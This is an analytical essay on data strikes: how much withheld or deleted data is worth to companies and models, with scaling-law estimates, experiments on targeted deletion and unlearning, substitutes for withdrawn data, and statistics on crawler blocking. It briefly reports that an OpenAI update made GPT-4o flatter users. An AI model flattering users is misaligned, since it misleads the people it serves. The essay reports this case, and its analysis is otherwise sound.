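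Each of the three big experiments produced a result that suits the company involved. Alibaba and Meta benefit if privacy rules look expensive, and Google benefits if news looks worthless. I don't take this as evidence of cheating, because random assignment leaves little room for it, but companies choose what to test and what to publish, and Google ran 16,871 live experiments in 2023 alone. Meta's arrangement was better than most because, although two of the four researchers worked for the company at the time, it had no right to block publication based on the findings.

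A test of a day or a week can overstate or understate the long-term value of data. Given more time, Alibaba's customers might have become better at using the search bar, or grown tired of searching and gone to a competitor. Yuan and colleagues warn against extending their results to longer periods, since the platform could also redesign its homepage to suit the remaining data.

Google's test probably understates what it would cost Google if publishers left openly but stayed on a rival search engine. When 1 percent of users stop seeing newspapers in their results, few of them will realise that Google has removed anything. In an open departure, publishers could tell their readers where to go instead, and the rival could advertise that it still had the news. If every search engine lost the news at once, users would have less reason to switch, and the cost to Google could be lower.

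The same problem affects the Meta result. Each campaign lost its purchase data while competitors bidding for the same people kept theirs. Wernerfelt and colleagues say their experiment doesn't show what would happen if all advertisers lost the data at once, because prices would change and companies would look for new methods.

Finally, a company's revenue doesn't reflect everything that data does for people. Google may earn nothing when someone finds a reliable article about an election. A Netflix subscriber who watches less because of worse recommendations pays the same fee until they cancel. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that Netflix would lose 12 percent of its engagement without personalisation, but this doesn't measure lost revenue. Their estimate comes from a model of viewers' choices, which they checked against a randomised experiment that altered recommendations.

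### What a million customers' data would be worth

To get from an effect per customer to the value of a group's data, multiply:

$$\text{value per year} = N \times d \times t \times m$$

*N* is the number of people, *d* is the sales lost per person per day, *t* is the number of days a year they use the service, and *m* is the share of sales the company keeps.

Suppose a million Alibaba customers withdraw their personal data from the homepage. The experiment gives a value for *d* of 0.522. The other numbers are invented: each customer visits on 100 days a year, and the company keeps 5 percent of sales. The value is 1,000,000 × 0.522 × 100 × 0.05, or 2.6 million a year, which is 2.6 per customer in the paper's units. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

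| Assumption | Value per year (millions) |
|---|---|
| As above | 2.6 |
| Count only homepage sales | 5.5 |
| Use the high end of the 95% interval | 5.8 |
| Use the low end | −0.6 |
| Customers adapt after 10 days of visits | 0.26 |

The calculation also assumes that these customers are like the ones in the experiment. A group of new customers from small towns would probably be worth more per person, at least on the homepage.

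Multiplying by *N* works because each customer's withdrawal affects only their own recommendations. If Alibaba also had to retrain without the million customers' data, everybody else's recommendations might get slightly worse. If 99 million other customers each spent 0.005 less per day, a fall of about 0.05 percent, the total loss would be 495,000 per day, nearly as much as the 522,000 lost from the people who withdrew.

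None of the experiments above could have detected this loss, because the treated users and the control group would both have been using the retrained model. The company would have to train two models, one with the data and one without, and randomly assign customers to them. Meta did this with chat assistants optimized for hearts, but it measured hearts rather than money. Even with two models, the company would need about 25 billion customer-days, or 100 million customers for eight months, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a loss of 0.005, because sales vary so much from person to person. A quality score is more sensitive to an effect that small and widely spread, although it doesn't measure the loss in dollars.

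## Whether an organised withdrawal would degrade a model

The damage from a withdrawal depends on which data people remove as well as how much. It is easiest to calculate when the people who leave are a random sample of all contributors.

### A random sample of contributors leaves

A language model's loss falls as its training data grows, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, examine the usual formula for this curve:

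$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because text is never fully predictable. Everything above *E* is the reducible loss. If the model is so large that only data holds it back, the reducible loss is proportional to *D*<sup>−*b*</sup>, and removing a share *s* of the data multiplies it by

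$$(1 - s)^{-b}$$

The formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models in 2022 and published an exponent *b* of 0.28. At that exponent, losing 8 percent of the data, about the share Fan and colleagues removed when they left out sites that block AI crawlers, raises the reducible loss by 2.4 percent. Losing 30 percent raises it by 10.5 percent, and losing 90 percent raises it by about 91 percent.

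Later estimates of the exponent are both higher and lower. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from a published chart, refitted the formula and got 0.366. Their figure differs because the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports 0.44 to 0.46 from much the same results. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta fitted the formula to two newer sets of training runs and got 0.24 and 0.31.

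| Exponent *b* | 8% of data lost | 30% lost | 90% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | +2.0% | +8.9% | +74% |
| 0.28 | +2.4% | +10.5% | +91% |
| 0.31 | +2.6% | +11.7% | +104% |
| 0.366 | +3.1% | +13.9% | +132% |
| 0.46 | +3.9% | +17.8% | +188% |

A larger exponent doesn't necessarily mean more damage, because the other constants change with it. For a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted give a data term of only 0.075 in a total loss of 1.97, so losing a random 30 percent of the data adds about 0.010. With the original constants, the exponent is smaller but the increase is 0.015. Both increases are small, given that the loss of the 300-million-parameter model described earlier varied by about 0.008 between runs on identical data.

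The harm is easier to grasp when expressed as a reduction in parameters. With the same refitted constants, losing 30 percent of the data does as much harm as building the model with 49 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which few users would notice. Losing 90 percent does as much harm as building it with 7 billion, which most users would notice.

The 90 percent figure is the least reliable. Videau and colleagues found that the formula's error is several percent of the total loss when a model has far too much or far too little data for its size, and the predicted effect is only about 5 percent. They also found that size and data interact, so the same removal degrades a large model more than a small one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise finds that the exponent varies with model size. The exponent probably varies with the text too. *Deriving neural scaling laws from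 the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts it from how quickly the correlation between words in a collection fades with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. The predictions matched experiments on two small collections.

Whatever the exponent, the calculation assumes that the remaining data is a fair sample of the original and that the developer has nothing else to train on. A developer that has more text than it can train on would lose nothing from a random withdrawal.

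### Everyone who writes about one subject leaves

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, tested a different kind of withdrawal, concentrated on one subject. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters after removing 97 percent of the documents about the programming language Rust. Rust made up only about 0.2 percent of the text, and at an exponent of 0.28, removing that much text at random would raise the reducible loss by 0.06 percent.

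The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model trained on all the data. When both models wrote short Rust functions, 18 percent of its attempts compiled, compared with 45 percent for the model trained on all the data. The researchers trained each model only once, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise.

Missing training can leave a model with a weakness that persists as the model improves overall. In chess experiments, Marosi and Antal gave some models no training on how to reply to a check. As these models improved at the rest of the game, they fell further behind fully trained models at getting out of check.

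However, the damage was easy to repair. When the researchers gave the Rust-deprived model the full text again, it closed half of the accuracy gap with 2.1 percent of the tokens that the other model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. After more training, equal to 13 percent of its training tokens, 37 percent of its functions compiled, against 41 percent for the other model. People who withhold text on a subject therefore have to keep withholding it. If one large archive leaked, or one publisher settled, the company could undo much of the damage with little extra training.

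### People choose the deletions that do most harm

Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, tested how much more damage people could do by choosing what to delete. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It classified about 88 percent of the test pictures correctly. They then deleted 9,000 pictures, 1,000 at a time, and retrained after each round. These are averages over four trials:

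| Pictures deleted | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| Random | 83.2% |
| Highest Shapley values, ranked once at the start | 81.6% |
| Highest Shapley values, ranked again after every round | 62.7% |

Withdrawing pictures according to a single ranking of their value did only slightly more damage than withdrawing them at random. When the pictures were ranked again after each round, the model lost about 25 points, roughly five times the loss from random withdrawal. Overlap between pictures probably explains much of the difference. A picture with several near-copies has a low value at first, but the last copy becomes valuable once the others have gone, and the pictures have to be ranked again to identify it.

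Even random deletion did more harm than the language-model exponent implies. The error rate rose by around 40 percent, from about 12 to 16.8 percent, whereas an exponent of 0.28 implies a 13 percent increase for the same share of data. An exponent fitted to prediction loss on text is a poor guide to accuracy on pictures.

Cianfarani and Cohen use a small example to explain why it helps to know the whole dataset. Suppose a model is used on cases that come half from group A and half from group B. The model gets every case from a group right if it was trained on at least one example from that group. Otherwise it guesses and is right half of the time. Deleting all of one group's training examples therefore raises the error rate by 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4.

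Suppose each group has about 500 examples, with some random variation, and people can delete 500 in total. Each group has a roughly even chance of being small enough to delete completely. People who can see the whole dataset target the smaller group, and they fail only if both groups are too big, which happens a quarter of the time. Their expected damage is 3/4 × 1/4, or 3/16. People acting alone don't know which group is smaller, so they have to guess, and they succeed half of the time. Their expected damage is 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/8.

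Both make the same number of deletions, but shared knowledge makes those deletions 1.5 times as harmful. The advantage could be larger in other situations, and Cianfarani and Cohen don't establish a maximum. Real models usually get worse gradually instead of failing when the last training example is deleted. Still, this case shows how a strike could remove nearly all of a group's data and have very little effect.

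Real strikers would struggle to push a model down to anything like 62.7 percent. They would need a copy of the training set, which companies rarely publish, and enough computing power to estimate the value of everything in it repeatedly. Then they would have to persuade the particular people whose data ranked highest to withdraw it. They wouldn't need to see the retrained models, though. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that if the company retrains from scratch, people with full knowledge of the data can in principle work out the best set of deletions in advance, so the single ranking did badly because it chose the deletions poorly, not because it chose them before retraining.

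### The company unlearns the data instead of retraining

A company that receives deletion requests could use unlearning instead of retraining. Unlearning changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the deleted data. Cianfarani and Cohen repeated their experiment with two approximate unlearning methods. With one, which trains the model further on the deleted pictures with random labels, accuracy fell in much the same way as with retraining.

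The other method, SCRUB, largely prevented the loss. It trains a copy of the model to agree with the original on the remaining pictures but not on the deleted ones. Accuracy rose after the first round, probably because of the extra training, and then fell only slightly or not at all. Deleting the 9,000 pictures with the highest initial Shapley values did no apparent damage. Deleting pictures chosen by a new ranking after each round did some, but far less than when the company retrained the model.

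This result gives strikers reason to doubt that the pictures' influence has been fully removed from the model. If it had been, the model would perform like one trained without them. If the model performs much better, it has probably kept some of what it learned from the pictures, although the extra training may account for part of the difference.

Marosi and Antal found more direct evidence that unlearning can leave a skill mostly intact. They trained chess models to respond to check, then used an unlearning method to suppress the skill. They then resumed ordinary training, still leaving out replies to check, and the models' score for this skill rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1 within 12 steps. The scores of models that had never learned the skill hardly changed.

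Vincent and colleagues use the term "data laundering" for keeping the weights that a model learned from data that has since been deleted. If the law permits it, a company could delete the data in response to a deletion strike and still have a product almost as good as before.

### What the company can use instead

A developer's cheapest substitute for withdrawn data is the data it already has. A crawler block normally stops only new collection, so the developer can keep training on pages it downloaded earlier. *Apertus* (2025) describes a language model whose developers chose not to do this. They identified sites that blocked AI crawlers and removed those sites' pages from all the older crawls too. A developer that keeps its old copies should lose no quality on older material, but the copies will go out of date.

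A company can also train a new model on text written by an old one that learned from the withdrawn work. An opt-out has no effect on the old model, as *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) points out. Videau and colleagues describe an earlier formula that predicts such a student model's performance from the teacher's loss, the student's size and the amount of text. This makes it plausible that much of the withdrawn data's value would survive. But nobody seems to have published the obvious test, which is to remove some data, replace it with text from an old model, and compare the resulting model with one trained on the original data.

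Republished text, for which there is better evidence, helps to explain why removing the blocked sites made so little difference to Fan and colleagues' small models. *Yes, But Not Always* describes opting out every copy of a work as unachievable. The remaining copies protect a company against losing news or famous books, but not private conversations or specialised material that nobody has copied.

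The Comma models in *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) show that licensed text is enough to build a usable model, but comparing them with Llama can't establish that the licensed text replaced everything missing. A company would also have to find someone willing to license the particular material the strikers withdrew.

A company can also get more out of its remaining text by having a model rewrite it. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web pages. Adding 32 rewritten versions of each page lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41. They estimate that this helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. Inserting generated explanations into each page instead raised that estimate to 1.80 times.

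If those ratios held for a large developer, it could lose a random 32 to 44 percent of its text and still recover its original score. This applies only if the developer wasn't already using these methods, since otherwise its score before the strike would already include the benefit. Kim and colleagues also used a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to write the additional text, so some of the gain may come from Llama's training data, although they argue that this isn't the whole explanation. Rewriting the remaining pages also can't recover a fact that appeared only on the missing ones.

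Another company's model could supply such facts if it had learned them. The best evidence that other models' outputs can replace user data comes from post-training. In the WildFeedback experiments described earlier, feedback generated by GPT-4 raised most scores nearly as much as feedback from real users did. But this substitute depends on some other developer having the data, so if a strike hit every developer at once, all their models would gradually fall out of date.

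### Scarce experts and scarce tests

In *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, Vincent accepts that harming a model's general abilities through collective action is harder than ever, and writes that AI companies will try to depend less on the public by using substitutes such as licensed, synthetic and private data. But he argues that this only moves the leverage to data that remains scarce. Companies now sell general-purpose models for more and more kinds of work, and in some fields only a few people have good data or can judge whether an answer is right.

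He thinks withholding evaluation data could be especially powerful in the short term. Companies use this data, such as difficult questions and experts' judgments of the answers, to test their models. Without it, a company may not know which version of a model to release. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows how much a missing test can matter, although OpenAI lacked the test because it hadn't made one, not because anyone had withheld it.

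The Rust experiment supports Vincent's argument about specialised data, since removing 0.2 percent of the text badly damaged one skill. But the same study contains the best evidence against him. As a model improved at everything else, it needed less data to acquire a missing skill. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal withheld training on the names of countries' capitals, then restored it at different points in a 7-billion-parameter model's training. When they restored it at three successive late points, the model needed 15, 11 and 1.8 percent of the tokens it would have needed to learn the capitals from scratch. If other specialised skills behave like this, a company will need less and less data from experts as its models improve.

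A small group of experts is also easy to divide. If ten people can write good test questions for a field, the company may need to hire only one or two of them, and it can afford to pay well. The others would have more power if each knew something the rest didn't. If the company can't hire any of them, it might accept a poor product in a field with few customers.

There is hardly any evidence either way on whether withholding evaluation data would degrade a model. Vincent cites research on benchmarks that models have outgrown, which suggests that good tests are in demand. The research doesn't measure how much worse a released model would be if the company had gone without such tests. I find his argument convincing for fields where experts are few, well organised and unwilling to sell, but there may not be many such fields.

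### Withdrawals that have happened

News publishers are carrying out one of the largest withdrawals. Search Engine Journal reports that 79 percent of 100 leading news sites in the United States and Britain block at least one crawler that collects training data. Press Gazette puts the share at 81 percent for the American sites and 77 percent for the British ones. By June 2026, Reuters and *Time* were blocking all AI crawlers except those they had approved (Southern, 2026, *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*). The *Wall Street Journal* has since begun blocking bots by default too (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*).

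Blocking is much less common elsewhere. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites in November and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these, 17.8 percent blocked Common Crawl and 16.8 percent blocked OpenAI's training crawler. AnswerIndex first reported about 26 and 25 percent because it counted sites that refused to show the file as blocking all crawlers.

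The rate is lower still on ordinary websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, examined 3.4 million sites in October and found that the share opting out of AI training ranged from 0.70 percent in Germany to 3.82 percent in the Czech Republic. Many of the owners may not have known they had opted out, since a web platform's default setting was responsible for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs and 71 percent of the Slovak ones. Between 60 and 95 percent of a platform's sites had the opt-out when it was the default, compared with at most 2.1 percent when customers had to switch it on themselves. An organiser would probably achieve more by persuading one large platform to change its default than by campaigning among site owners.

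Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that respects these blocks is left with training data that contains a larger share of misinformation, and a calculation based only on the amount of text can't account for that change.

Respecting the blocks is still largely voluntary. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have backed a common signal for opting out of training, but that publishers have to rely on the companies to honour it. *Yes, But Not Always* cites evidence that many bots rarely check robots.txt and that bots comply less as the instructions become stricter.

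No developer seems to have published a measurement of how the blocks have affected a model it sells. Fan and colleagues' small models are still the closest evidence. Apertus shows that a developer can build a model without data from the blocked sites, but we can't tell from one model how much better it would have been with that data.

Forum protests and user boycotts provide even less evidence. In 2015, Reddit moderators disabled their communities in protest and many users moved to competing sites. Vincent and colleagues cite this example but report no effect on any model. They also cite a study in which only a minority of people who deleted the dating app Grindr tried to close their accounts or remove their data. People who leave without doing either stop supplying new data, but the company can still train on their old data.

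The organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed 1.5 million participants. If ChatGPT had 500 million users at the time, that would be 0.3 percent of them, and with an exponent of 0.28, losing that share of the data would raise reducible loss by less than 0.1 percent. This estimate is rough because the published exponents are for pretraining, and companies use chats mainly in post-training. Even if everyone had joined the National Data Strike's one day away from social media, they would have withheld only about 0.3 percent of a year's new data, plus whatever they withheld by changing their privacy settings. The *Short Guide* says that use of Claude seemed to surge during the QuitGPT boycott, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any effect on its models.

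Some tests would miss any damage caused by a withdrawal. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a revised version of a test of short factual questions. Its developers removed questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI training, which cut the set by 30.4 percent, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. The developers note that the answers to such niche questions may appear on very few websites. A model trained without those publishers would be most likely to fail on the removed questions.
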